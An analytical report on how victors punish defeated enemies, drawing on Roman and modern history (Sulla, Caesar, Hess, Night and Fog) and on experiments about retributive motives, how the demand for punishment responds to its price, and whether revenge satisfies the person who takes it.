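# How unconstrained victors punish defeated enemies

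## What it means to punish a defeated enemy for its own sake

Some victors in wars and power struggles have pardoned almost all their opponents, while others have gone on killing, imprisoning or dispossessing them for years after the fighting stopped. Much of this punishment serves a purpose such as security or profit, but victors may also inflict some of it because they believe the losers deserve it. Evidence from history, economics and psychology bears on how large that part is and whether it grows when punishment carries less risk and expense.

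After winning a civil war in 82 BC, the Roman general Lucius Cornelius Sulla told an assembly that he would not spare any of his enemies, according to the Greek historian Appian's *Civil Wars*. He then "proscribed" about 40 senators and 1,600 knights (the wealthy order below the Senate), outlawing them by name and paying anyone who killed them. He kept the list open for months, and by one ancient count it reached 4,700 names. Spies hunted those who had fled. Sulla confiscated the property of the proscribed and took away the civil rights of their sons and grandsons.

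In 49 BC, early in his civil war against Pompey, Julius Caesar chose to spare defeated enemies rather than punish them. Canfora (2013), in *Caesar's 'Programme'*, quotes the letter in which Caesar explained this policy to two advisers. Caesar wrote that cruelty had brought other victors, except Sulla, hatred and short-lived victories, and that he did not intend to imitate Sulla. He called kindness "a new way of conquering". He had just freed two of Pompey's engineering officers and hoped they would urge Pompey to make peace. Suetonius, in *The Life of Julius Caesar*, adds that Caesar counted neutrals as friends, while Pompey threatened to treat them as enemies. Some of the men Caesar pardoned went back to fighting him, and others joined the plot that killed him in 44 BC.

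Caesar's mercy was a strategy, as he said himself. Sulla's killings may have been partly strategic too, so the motive behind a punishment has to be judged separately from its cruelty.

### Retribution and the motives that resemble it

Retribution is harm that a person inflicts because they think the target deserves it, whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) isolates the idea with a thought experiment. A judge must sentence a rapist who can no longer offend because of an illness. The judge could send him to a pleasant tropical island, on condition that he regularly puts on prison clothes for a camera, so that the public believes he is serving hard time. Nobody will discover the trick, so the films deter others as well as a real sentence would. Anyone who still wants him to suffer more has a retributive reason for wanting it.

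Philosophers who defend retribution attach two conditions: the punisher must not knowingly punish the innocent, and must not punish the guilty more than they deserve. A victor can have a retributive motive and ignore both. The motive is retributive if the victor believes the targets deserve the harm, and a victor may believe this of a whole town. Revenge is closely related. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that revenge is personal and involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution need involve no emotion, or only pleasure at justice being done. This report still counts revenge as retribution when the avenger believes the target deserved the harm.

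Instrumental punishment serves some further purpose. Deterrence frightens the target, or people watching, out of future acts. Incapacitation takes away the target's power to act, through prison, exile or death. Plunder takes land, money or labour and may use guilt as a pretext. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would make the victor stop. A victor who wants deterrence would accept the island and the films. One who wants incapacitation stops when the enemy can no longer fight, and a plunderer stops when there is nothing left to take. A retributive victor stops when the losers have suffered enough, and only the victor decides when that is.

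Spite is harming others without any grievance against them. Economists study it with the "joy of destruction" game, in which players can give something up to destroy what a stranger has. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* describes work by Prediger and colleagues, who found more of this behaviour where resources were scarcer. Biologists use the word more strictly. Raihani and Bshary (2019) explain in *Punishment* that a spiteful animal lowers its own lifetime reproductive success to lower another's.

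*David Althaus's Shortform* contrasts sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, with fanatics, who may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers". The two can look the same to the victim, but only fanatics need targets they consider guilty, which may include most of humanity.

### What holds victors back

An unconstrained victor is a winner whom no rival power, law, ally or need for the losers' cooperation effectively limits. It is a matter of degree. Sulla came close: by Appian's account his only remaining armed enemy was far away in Spain, and at home there was no longer any occasion for laws or elections because everyone was in hiding or silent. Even so he depended on his soldiers, and paid them in confiscated land. Seven things commonly limit a victor:

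- Money and guards. In the 1980s Spandau prison in West Berlin held one man, Hitler's former deputy Rudolf Hess. It cost about $1 million a year and employed 35 wardens, cooks and maintenance men, as Greenwald (1987) reported in *Rudolf Hess*, an obituary for Time magazine.
- The losers' labour and skills. A victor who jails farmers, engineers and tax officials has to do without their work or train replacements.
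- Foreign pressure. Allies and trading partners can make harshness expensive, though only if they try. The Western powers thought that Hess had paid his debt, yet they never campaigned in public for his release, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *West German court rejects appeal to free Rudolf Hess* (1981).
- Fear of reprisal. Raihani and Bshary, reviewing laboratory and field studies, conclude that punishment often provokes retaliation instead of cooperation. Caesar's remark about hatred makes the same point.
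- Poor information about who did what. Sulla said in public that he was proscribing as many men as he could remember and would add the ones he had forgotten later. He bought the rest of his information from informers, and the accusations fell mostly on the rich.
- The reluctance of subordinates. Sulla offered two talents, a large sum, for each killing, and made it a capital crime to shelter a proscribed man, even for the man's own brother or son. He would hardly have needed both measures if Romans had been eager to help.
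- Death. It puts prisoners beyond reach, and it removes victors, whose successors may care less about old enemies.

### Why motives are hard to read

A single punishment can serve several motives. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) designed six small money games to distinguish these motives. In one game, a player with 70 pence is paired with a partner who has 50 and can steal 20. After a theft, the victim has 50 and the thief 70, and the victim can pay 10 pence to destroy 30 of the thief's, which leaves both with 40. Paying takes revenge, may discourage another theft and makes the two players equal, so the choice alone does not show why the victim made it.

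The other games change one feature at a time. In one, the fine is no bigger than the fee, so punishing hurts the thief without narrowing the gap between thief and victim. In another, a computer decides whether the theft happens, so there is nobody to deter. Among 2,010 people in Britain and the United States, the most common strategy was never to punish. The choices of those who did punish fitted a wish for equal payoffs better than a wish to change anyone's behaviour. These were strangers playing once for pence, so the result should not be extended to generals. Historians also have to separate motives for punishment, but they cannot rerun Sulla's victory without the confiscated land to see whether he would still have punished his enemies.

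Sulla punished his enemies from several motives at once. He said he would take vengeance on officers who had acted against him after the day the consul Scipio broke an agreement with him. That sounds like desert, because it ties the harm to a wrong. Appian also says that Sulla spoke in order to inspire terror, which is deterrence. The land he seized was plunder for his troops, but it also provided security. The troops settled in garrisons across Italy and defended his arrangements even after his death, because they needed those arrangements to keep their farms.

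Three signs nevertheless suggest a retributive motive: the victor keeps punishing after the target is harmless, puts more resources into the punishment than it gains from it, or hides the punishment from anyone it could deter. Each is evidence against some instrumental explanation, but each can mislead.

Rudolf Hess's imprisonment is a good test case for punishment that continues after the prisoner has stopped being dangerous. He had been in custody since May 1941, when he flew to Scotland on his own peace mission, before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The Nuremberg judges acquitted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity but sentenced him to life for crimes against peace. He was Spandau's only prisoner from 1966 until he hanged himself there in 1987, aged 93. Britain, France and the United States were willing to free him. The Soviet Union refused, and its leader, Leonid Brezhnev,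 said that "to release Rudolf Hess would be an insult to the Soviet people".

That is the language of deserved punishment, but Goda's *Tales from Spandau* shows that the prison had other uses. The four wartime allies still claimed to govern Berlin jointly, and Spandau was one of the last two places where they worked together. The Western powers feared that leaving it, or moving the prisoners out of the city, would strengthen Soviet efforts to push them out of Berlin. For Moscow, the prison was a foothold in the western half. Soviet officials also worried about a Nazi revival, which Hess's name might have helped even if the old man himself was harmless. Before releasing his body to the family, they wanted his uniform, watch and even denture plates destroyed so that nobody could make relics of them. Yet joint rule over Berlin required only that the prison have a prisoner, so retribution more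 likely explains why, as Goda says, the Soviets resisted most attempts to make the prisoners' lives easier.

A punishment that takes great effort can look like vengeance for its own sake if an outsider misses what the victor gained or overestimates the effort. An example is the Roman siege of Masada, the desert fortress where Jewish rebels held out after Rome had crushed their revolt and taken Jerusalem in AD 70. According to the London Review of Books' *Masada*, 967 men, women and children faced a legion about eight times their number. The Romans walled them in and built a ramp up to the fortress. In the view of Livius' *Roman Jewish Wars*, the rebels were not really dangerous and patrols around the nearby towns would have contained them, but Rome needed an impressive victory to restore its prestige after a civil war and another revolt, in the Rhineland. The siege may also have taken less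 effort than historians assumed. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Roman Siege of Masada* (2024) describes a study that measured the siegeworks with drones and digital models and worked out how fast soldiers could have built them. The researchers concluded that the siege lasted a couple of weeks, where earlier accounts had supposed a couple of years.

Secrecy seems the strongest sign that a victor is punishing for its own sake, since a punishment that nobody knows about cannot frighten anyone, but hiding only part of a punishment can be a way to frighten people. The Nazi decree known as Night and Fog is an example. Under the orders in *Regulations for the Night and Fog program* (Keitel, Himmler and Scharfe, 1942), military courts in occupied western Europe were to try civilians who resisted only if they could pass a death sentence within eight days of arrest. The army was to take everyone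 else to Germany in secret and tell anyone who asked only that the person was under arrest. People in Norway or France therefore knew that someone had vanished, but not what happened to them afterwards. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, who issued the orders for Hitler, argued that prison sentences, even for life, would look like weakness, and that lasting intimidation required either execution or keeping relatives and neighbours ignorant of the prisoner's fate. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the decree replaced a policy that had relied on long prison terms, "re-education" and hostages.

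Secret punishment is therefore evidence of retribution only when the people the victor might want to frighten do not know it happened. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) created this condition in the laboratory by letting people pay to punish someone who would never learn of it. Both victims and uninvolved observers frequently did so. This is better evidence of a retributive motive than any historical case is likely to give, but *Does suffering suffice?* raises the possibility that people who punish in secret are following a habit of protecting their reputation, which persists when nobody is watching. It also points out that people punished more when the target would find out, so they were also motivated by deterrence or the wish to send a message.

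### Scope, severity and duration

Victors' punishments can be compared by scope (how many people are punished), severity (how harshly) and duration (for how long). These do not always rise and fall together. Sulla's proscriptions were wide in scope and extremely severe, and the loss of civil rights extended their duration to the third generation. Imprisonment at Spandau was tiny in scope, with seven men at the start and one at the end, but it lasted forty years. A victor who loses interest in executions may still keep a list of suspect families, so the punishment becomes less severe but lasts longer.

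Artificial intelligence might loosen several limits on victors at once, for example by watching prisoners, searching records for culprits or doing work that once required the losers or willing subordinates. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists retribution by dictators with powerful technology among the possible causes of suffering on a vast scale. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, gave answers that consistently favoured extreme, endless suffering for evil people.

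Evidence on how victors behave comes from experiments and historical cases. Experiments measure how much people pay to punish as the price changes, whether revenge satisfies the person who takes it, and when people blame a group for what some of its members did. They can isolate a motive, but the stakes are small and the participants are not victors in a war. Historical cases have real stakes, but the victors' motives are mixed. The cases are England after the monarchy returned in 1660, Stalin's pursuit of Trotsky and other beaten rivals, Franco's Spain, Germany under Allied occupation, the inherited class labels of China and North Korea, and Belarus since 2020. In England and Germany the victors punished fewer people than they could have, so those two cases are the best for studying which limits worked.

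## How much people punish when it costs them less

Punishment gets cheaper for a victor when guards cost less, records make culprits easier to find, or somebody else pays the bill. Economists have studied how people respond to cheaper punishment by selling it in the laboratory at different prices. The price is what a person gives up to take a dollar from somebody else, such as 30 cents. People who punish only to gain something later should buy none when there is nothing to gain, but people who like punishing should buy more as the price falls, as they would with anything else they like.

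### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game, a small model of any shared project that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Someone who takes the benefit without paying is a free rider. Anderson and Putterman, in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, ran a version with 216 people whom they recruited at the University of Rhode Island and Brown University. Each round went as follows:

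1. A computer puts three strangers in a group and gives each of them ten experimental dollars, worth 25 real cents apiece.
2. Each player decides in private how much to keep and how much to put into a group account. Every dollar in the account pays 60 cents to each of the three, including anyone who put in nothing.
3. Each player sees what the other two gave and learns his or her own price of punishment for that round.
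4. Each player decides how many dollars to take from each of the others, and pays the price for every dollar taken. The money goes back to the researchers, so the punisher gains nothing from it.
5. Players learn how much they lost in total, but not who took it, and then move to a completely new group.

Before any punishment, each player has $18 if all three put in everything and $10 if nobody puts in anything. If one player keeps their $10 while the other two put in everything, that player has $22 and the others have $12 each, which they may well resent.

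Players knew that no two of them would meet more than once, so a punisher could not profit by frightening the target into better behaviour. A player might still have punished free riders to make them behave better toward whoever met them next. But Anderson and Putterman found no significant drop in punishment in the fifth and last round, when nobody would meet the target again. Targets did learn how much they had lost, so punishers may still have wanted to send a message.

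Each player faced five prices in random order, one per round. Some sessions used prices of 0, 30, 60, 90 and 120 cents per dollar of harm, others 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 cents, and the rest 30 to 70 cents.

### More harm for less money

Players punished in 31 per cent of their 2,160 opportunities, and 68 per cent of them paid to punish at least once. They bought less punishment as the price rose. The table gives the average harm per target, including the many cases where players chose to do no harm. The spending and elasticities are simple calculations from those averages.

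| Price per dollar of harm | Average harm per target | Punisher's spending per target | Elasticity from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over $3 | 0 | – |
| 5 cents | $1.95 | 10 cents | – |
| 10 cents | $1.62 | 16 cents | −0.28 |
| 60 cents | $0.49 | 29 cents | −0.75 |
| 120 cents | $0.38 | 46 cents | −0.38 |

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in the price. Demand is inelastic if this is smaller than one in size. Between 5 and 10 cents, the price rises by 67 per cent and the harm falls by 18.5 per cent, measuring each change against the midpoint of the two values, so the elasticity is −0.28. Halving the price from 10 cents to 5 raised the harm by a fifth, so the target lost more while the punisher spent less. A price cut always has this effect when demand is inelastic, so a limited budget restrains a punisher less and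 less as the price falls.

These elasticities are rough. The players who faced prices of 5 and 10 cents were not the ones who faced 60 and 120, and the averages don't account for how badly each target had behaved. In Anderson and Putterman's statistical model, which does account for behaviour, raising the price from 40 to 90 cents halves the punishment that a player can expect for giving $2 less than the others. That is an elasticity of about −0.9, which is steeper than the table suggests but still inelastic.

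When punishment was free, players did a little over $3 of harm on average, when a typical target had about $15 to lose. If the elasticity had stayed at −0.28, the harm would have grown without limit as the price approached zero. In 44 per cent of the decisions where punishment was free, players did no harm at all. Those who did punish took more than $5 on average, roughly a third of what a typical target had.

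However, the rules did not let anyone take more from a target than the target had earned in that round. A player who wanted to take exactly that much would have typed the same number as a player who wanted to ruin the target for life. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a few people want to punish without limit, although the results do suggest that most people do not.

### Who gets punished when punishment is free

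When punishment was free, players mainly punished free riders, although selfish players would have had no reason to prefer one choice to another and could have chosen at random. A player who gave $2 less than the others could expect to lose $3.26, and one who gave $4 less could expect to lose $4.58. Anderson and Putterman conclude that people generally will not punish a target who has not "earned" it, even when punishing is free.

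Their figures also show punishment of players who had given at least the average. When the price of punishing fell to zero, the expected punishment of a player who had given exactly the average rose by about 0.78 units, or 78 experimental cents. Across all prices, 23 per cent of punishments hit the group's highest contributor or someone tied for highest. Cheaper punishment was thus more severe for low contributors and slightly wider in scope.

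In the sessions where taking a dollar from another player cost $1.20, 14 of the 72 players did so, 23 times in all. In 17 of those cases the target had given no more than the punisher, so the target was already level or ahead and paying put the punisher further behind. A wish for equal payoffs cannot explain those 17 cases, though it best fitted the choices in the money games of Claessens and colleagues.

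Players differed widely in how much they punished, and Anderson and Putterman sorted them statistically into three types. About 31 per cent almost never punished and took an average of 24 cents from each target. Another 47 per cent punished about a third of the time, mostly when the target had given too little. The remaining 22 per cent punished two-thirds of the time and took $2.00 on average, with little regard for what the target had done unless punishment was free. The most punitive type did about eight times as much harm as the least punitive, whereas cutting the price from 60 cents to 5 multiplied the average harm by four, so in this experiment the harm depended more on who held the power to punish than on the price.

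### How well the result holds up

Carpenter (2006), in *The demand for punishment*, tested higher prices on 72 students at Middlebury College. They played 15 rounds in groups of four that were reshuffled each round, and each player could see and punish only one other member. The price ranged from 0.25 to 4 units per unit of harm, rising in some sessions and falling in others. The raw price elasticity of punishment was −1.22, but part of that reflected changes in free riding as the price moved. After allowing for this, Carpenter put the elasticity at −0.79. In the rising-price sessions, players stopped punishing altogether at a price of 4.

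Carpenter also found that free riders who punished other free riders reacted most to the price, with an elasticity of −1.03. The elasticity was −0.34 for players who gave generously and punished those who did not. These groups had only about 22 people each, so the numbers are imprecise. Carpenter explains the difference by suggesting that the generous players were following a norm and did not much care what it cost them to uphold it. They went on punishing even though punished players gave no more in the next round. If the same holds outside the laboratory, the victors most convinced of their own righteousness would be the hardest to restrain by making punishment expensive.

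When punishment can still change behaviour, making it cheaper does not always increase the total harm. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, kept groups of four together for ten rounds and varied how much income each unit spent on punishment destroyed. The 24 players in each version destroyed 300 units in total when each unit spent destroyed one, 512 when it destroyed two and 606 when it destroyed three, but only 408 when it destroyed four. In that last version, the threat of punishment led players to give an average of 17 of their 20 units to the group, against 8 in the weakest version, so there was less to punish. The threat cannot reduce punishment in this way when a victor punishes people for what they did during the war, because those acts have already happened.

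*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment with this game. It tested 360 versions with 7,100 participants, varying the cost and impact of punishment along with a dozen other features. In the first wave, the option to punish raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players could give, but groups ended up poorer on average once the cost of punishing was counted. The best predictor of how well a group did was whether its members could talk to each other, and the harm done per coin spent was almost useless as a predictor. The experiment measured the group's welfare rather than how much punishment people bought, so it does not replicate the demand curves. It weakens the case that victors who can punish at little loss to themselves will create a better-ordered society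 by doing so.

### Do richer people punish more?

Victors often grow rich by winning, and they may spend some of the gain on punishment. The idea that richer victors punish more assumes that punishment is what economists call a "normal" good, which people buy more of as their income rises, rather than an "inferior" good, which they buy less of.

In Carpenter's raw data, a 1 per cent rise in a player's income went with a 0.27 per cent fall in the punishment the player bought. Much of this fall arose because free riders earn more than generous players and also have less reason to be angry, as Nikiforakis and Normann point out about a similar result of their own. When Carpenter controlled for how much each punisher had free ridden, the fall shrank to 0.09 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anderson and Putterman found no income effect either.

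The safest reading is that income made little difference. An earlier abstract of *The Demand for Punishment* described punishment as "an ordinary and normal good", but the later version calls it "inferior". The experiments are also a weak test of income's effect. A player's income varied by only a dollar or so from round to round, and nobody in Carpenter's sessions wanted more punishment than they could pay for, so extra money would not have changed how much they punished. More money could matter to a victor who wants to hold 100,000 prisoners and can feed only half of them. Even so, the evidence does not support the claim that wealth in itself makes people more punitive, and a forecast that relies on wealth as well as a lower price needs some other basis for the effect of wealth.

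### When somebody else pays

Victors seldom pay for punishment themselves. The treasury or the losers pay for it, or conscripts provide the labor by serving as guards. Similarly, in the United States, county prosecutors and judges largely decide who goes to prison, while the state pays for the prisons. Some critics call this a "correctional free lunch".

Ouss (2020), in *Misaligned incentives and the scale of incarceration in the United States*, studied what happened when California made counties pay more of the cost of incarcerating young offenders. Counties had been paying $25 a month for each young person they sent to the California Youth Authority, which ran the state's juvenile prisons. A law adopted in August 1996 raised the monthly fee to $150 for the most serious crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, and to between $1,300 and $2,600 for lesser ones. The top rate was the full cost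 of custody. The law changed who paid, but not the overall cost or who made the decisions.

Ouss compared monthly admissions before and after the law, using records of young people whom the criminal courts had sent to the Authority. Admissions dropped by between 38 and 63 per cent, depending on the method. There was no similar drop in admissions of 19-year-olds to adult prisons, for which counties faced no new fee. More detailed court records from Santa Clara and Orange counties show that officials dismissed or diverted more cases, rather than simply moving the young people to county lock-ups. Juvenile arrests did not rise, although Ouss cautions that the study could detect only short-run effects.

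The fee rose at least sixfold. For a sixfold increase, the drop in admissions implies an elasticity of between about −0.3 and −0.6, but the fee rose far more in other cases, so the true figure may be closer to zero. The officials' demand for punishment was therefore inelastic, like the students'. In the two counties, however, the drop was statistically clear only for lesser offences. The fee rose most for those offences, but officials may also have cared least about punishing them, and Ouss could not separate the two explanations.

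California made punishment more expensive, whereas the question about victors is what happens when it becomes less expensive. Ouss describes such a change in Israel, where the prison authority took over housing the people the police arrested. Arrests rose sharply, but the police were also spared the work of housing people, so the savings alone may not explain the rise. Ouss and Peysakhovich (2015), in *When Punishment Doesn’t Pay*, argue that people get a private satisfaction from punishing, which they call "cold glow", and weigh it against their own share of the cost instead of the cost to everyone. In their laboratory experiments, people chose harsher punishments when the public paid than when they had to pay, and the extra harshness did not reduce offending.

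Officials sometimes punish more because nobody has mentioned the cost. Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and Brosnan (2021), in *Correctional "Free Lunch"?*, asked 178 American prosecutors to recommend a sentence of up to ten years for an imaginary man who had sold 80 grams of methamphetamine. Prosecutors who read nothing about money recommended 3.69 years on average. Those who read that prison would cost the county $30,000 to $35,000 a year recommended 2.81. A third group, who read that prison would save the same sum by reducing crime, recommended 4.00 years, which was not significantly different from the first group's average. Three quarters of the prosecutors said judges should not consider the cost of a sentence, yet reading about the cost lowered sentences even among those who did not think it should count.

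The effect of telling judges what prison costs has varied. In *Nudges for Judges* (2022), Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues gave 87 Minnesota judges a robbery case. Half of them also read a list of the harm that prison would do, including the expense to taxpayers and the burden on the man's family. Those judges chose 61.6 months on average and the others 65.2, a difference of about 6 per cent within a state guideline that leaves judges little room. The same article reports an earlier study by Rachlinski and colleagues, in which judges who saw the cost of prison gave sentences about 30 per cent shorter in a rape case. All these cases were hypothetical, and the judges would not have paid the cost in any of them, so the studies measure the effect of being told about a cost rather than of paying it. They are still relevant to victors, whose officials may never be shown what punishment costs.

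About 20 per cent of the participants in one of Aharoni's studies of ordinary citizens said they would accept virtually any cost to see offenders punished, according to Science Trends' *Transparency About The Costs Of Incarceration Mitigates Sentencing Attitudes*.

People can also be paid to punish, like the Romans who collected two talents for each of Sulla's victims. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes a series of experiments on this. In one, with 950 people, a player either divided $20 with a partner or kept it all, and an onlooker could then take $5 or $10 from that player. Some of the players given this choice knew that the onlooker would earn a bonus for punishing. As the title indicates, the bonus undermined cooperation.

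### From students to victors

In the experiments, many people paid to punish a stranger when they had nothing to gain from it, and they punished more when it cost less. The result extends beyond American undergraduates. In *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, Egas and Riedl varied the cost and impact of punishment among a broader group of people and found that cooperation broke down where punishment was expensive or weak. Carpenter mentions lobster fishermen in Maine who risk heavy fines and prison to cut the trap lines, and sometimes blow up the boats, of rivals who take too much. People outside experiments may therefore risk much more to punish than students do.

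The exact numbers should not be applied to a war. Carpenter says his elasticity has little validity outside the experiment. In Anderson and Putterman's game, one unit of harm was worth 25 real cents, and the worst offence was keeping $2.50 instead of putting it into the group account. People punish more for bigger grievances at any given price. When a dollar of harm cost 30 cents, expected punishment rose from 0.43 units for a player who fell $2 short of the others to 0.73 for one who fell $4 short. Grievances in a civil war are far worse, so a victor would probably want much more punishment to begin with. Nobody knows whether that demand would change more or less than in the experiments as punishing became easier.

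The game leaves out some parts of a victor's position. The players were equals who could punish each other, and none of them needed a subordinate to carry out the punishment. They could take a few dollars but could not imprison or kill anyone. The California officials were closer to a victor's position because they were deciding about real custody within an institution, but they worked under laws and elections, and their targets were not a defeated enemy. The largest difference is duration. Anderson and Putterman's sessions lasted about 75 minutes and each grievance ended with its round, so the experiments cannot show whether people who can punish at no cost, year after year, eventually want to stop.

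## Whether revenge satisfies the person who takes it

Whether victors who can punish for years ever want to stop depends on how punishing affects their desire for revenge. If it satisfies that desire, they would punish heavily just after winning and then lose interest even if nothing restrained them, and the total harm would depend mainly on how large their grievance was. If punishing instead keeps the enemy on their minds, so that their anger lasts as long as the punishment does, they would go on until something external, such as the expense or their own death, made them stop.

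Most people who want revenge never take it. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, cites a study in which 64 per cent of students said they had desired revenge, 19 per cent had acted on the desire and 1.6 per cent had used physical violence. Victors, unlike most people, have the means to take revenge. The experiments below give ordinary people a safe way to hit back, so they are closer to the victors' position than everyday life is.

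### How punishers feel afterwards

People expect revenge to make them feel better, and some take it for that reason. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) describes an experiment by Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips in which students could retaliate against someone who had angered them. Students who believed that venting anger is good for people retaliated more harshly, unless they thought they had taken a pill that would keep their mood from changing.

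Carlsmith and colleagues tested whether revenge improves people's mood. They analysed responses from 45 students who each played a computer investment game with three simulated partners. One partner urged everybody to invest in a shared fund but repeatedly kept her own money. She ended with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51. Fifteen of the students could then fine other players anonymously, paying 5 cents for every 15 cents they took away. Fourteen of them paid, all to fine the free rider. Another 15 had no chance to punish, and the last 15 predicted how they would feel if they could punish her.

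A later experiment with 75 students repeated the game and added a group who saw another player fine the free rider. The table gives each group's average mood on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

| What the students did | First experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Had the chance to punish | 3.52 | 3.74 |
| Saw another player punish | – | 4.33 |
| Had no chance to punish | 4.79 | 4.58 |
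| Predicted how punishing would feel | 4.53 | 4.43 |

In both experiments, the students who could punish felt worse than those who could not, and worse than predicted. Carlsmith and colleagues attribute this to brooding. Ten minutes after the first game, the students who could punish rated how much they were thinking about the free rider at 4.33 out of 7, against 2.67 for those who could not. The gap in the later experiment was nearly the same. But another 98 students, who only read about the game, expected that punishing the free rider would help them put her out of their minds.

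The groups had only about 15 people each, and the statistical link from punishing to brooding to low mood was weak. The students who could not punish never heard that punishment was possible, so some of the difference may come from having to judge the free rider rather than from punishing. In the first experiment, students who punished more tended to feel worse, but this may be because the angriest students punished most. Nobody had a second chance to punish, so the experiments cannot show whether brooding makes people want to punish again.

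The wider evidence does not support the claim that revenge leaves people feeling worse. *Sweet or Bitter?*, a meta-analysis that Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik presented at a conference in 2026, pooled 98 samples with 14,238 participants. Revenge was associated with somewhat more positive feelings (a correlation of 0.19) and with no reliable rise in negative ones (0.06, with a margin of error that includes zero). It was unpleasant only in studies that were not preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not committed in advance to a prediction and a method of analysis. Carlsmith's result has therefore held up when the same team repeated the study, but not in the more rigorous studies. The meta-analysis also contradicts his result on who feels worse, since it found that watching revenge was unpleasant and carrying it out was not.

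Timing may explain part of the conflict. Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik found that the pleasure of revenge was strongest during the act and faded soon after. Scientists often cite brain scans by de Quervain and colleagues as proof that people enjoy punishing, because the scans showed activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward. But Carlsmith and colleagues point out that the scans covered the minute before the decision, when people were looking forward to punishing. Crockett and colleagues add that the striatum sometimes responds to unpleasant events.

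Revenge can also feel good and bad at the same time. Eadeh and colleagues found that reading about revenge worsened people's mood but also gave them positive feelings, according to ScienceBlog. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports experiments in which players could blast an opponent with noise. Punishing felt bad in itself, but vengeful players felt less bad when the target had provoked them.

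### What the offender has to understand

The free rider in Carlsmith's game never replied to her punishers. Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge sweet*, tested whether a reply matters. Victims might be satisfied by seeing the offender suffer, even through bad luck, or by the offender showing that he understands why they took revenge. The experiment varied whether the offender suffered through revenge or fate, and whether he signalled that he understood. Participants then had to recognise words as quickly as they could. People with an unfinished goal recognise words related to it faster, so a slower response to aggressive words suggests that the wish for revenge has been met. The wish was closest to being met when participants had taken revenge themselves and the offender signalled that he understood why. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*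 cites a similar result by Funk and colleagues, whose participants were more satisfied with a punishment when the offender responded to it.

Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues found that victims were more satisfied with how a conflict had ended if they felt empowered or thought the offender had changed morally, but only the belief that the offender had changed made them more willing to reconcile. Winning a war gives the victor power, so on this evidence it may satisfy the victor without making reconciliation more likely. The losers also have a strong reason to fake remorse. A victor who knows this may not believe them even when they repent, and so may go on wanting revenge.

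People will punish less harshly if they can tell the offender why. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, first asked 194 people to imagine that a partner had left them 85 per cent of a shared job for the same pay. They could then cut the partner's surprise $1 bonus and choose whether to send a message. Of the 169 who cut it, 63 per cent sent a message that gave the reason. In the main experiment, with 1,959 people, those who would otherwise have punished harshly accepted a milder punishment if they could explain it to the offender. Molnar and colleagues found that a wish to improve the offender's future behaviour did not explain this. Victors might therefore accept milder punishments if there are trials and public verdicts, as long as the accused has to listen.

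### Punishment the offender never learns about

Some people punish without letting the target know. In the imaginary bonus case, 32 of the 169 who cut the bonus sent no message, and another 18 told the partner the size of the bonus but not that it had been larger. Three in ten therefore chose to leave their target unaware of the punishment. One said the partner did not deserve an explanation.

Crockett and colleagues used hidden punishments, which could not deter anyone, and designed their experiment to rule out other motives too. The punishers were 111 men in Zurich, who each played 54 games with different strangers. In each game, two players could entrust five Swiss francs apiece to a third, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee returned half of it, a quarter or nothing to one of the players. The punisher then received five new francs and could spend them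 to reduce the trustee's earnings, paying 10 centimes for every 20 removed. The trustee did not know how much money there had been at the start, so a low final payment did not reveal a punishment.

Even when punishment was hidden, people more often punished trustees who had returned nothing than trustees who had been fair. In some games a computer chose how much to return, and punishers then spent less on punishing equally low returns. Envy or a dislike of unequal payoffs would have applied whether the trustee or the computer chose, so punishers were also reacting to the wrong itself. Men who had been cheated spent more on hidden punishment than men who had only seen someone else cheated.

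Unlike the Zurich experiment, *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010) found no drop in punishment when it was hidden. The 132 participants, from universities around Boston, played a public goods game in groups of four that changed every round. In some sessions, players learned after each round how much the others had taken from them. In the rest, they learned only the total, after ten rounds. The share of players who punished in a given round was about 12 percentage points higher when the news came late. Only 44 people played the version with immediate news, and behaviour varied a great deal between sessions, so the increase may be due to chance, but the delay does not seem to have made people punish less. The results may differ from Zurich's because the Boston targets did find out eventually, so players could still use punishment to send a message.

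Players in Boston also contributed more when they could not see the punishments, probably because they guessed that free riders were being fined. So the hidden fines seem to have deterred people, as the Night and Fog decree was meant to do.

These experiments seem to contradict Molnar and colleagues, who report very little evidence of "pure retributive preferences". The disagreement is partly about definitions. Molnar and colleagues use "retributive" for a wish to make the offender suffer, and class a wish to reduce the offender's payoff as a concern with fair shares. Crockett and colleagues call a hidden cut retribution if it responds to a deliberate wrong, which fits this report's definition. Both sets of results suggest that many people want the offender to end up worse off, and that many also want the offender to know why. Deterrence is not needed to explain either wish. *What Motivates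 Direct and Indirect Punishment* is consistent with this, since giving people different information about whether punishment could deter did not change how much they punished.

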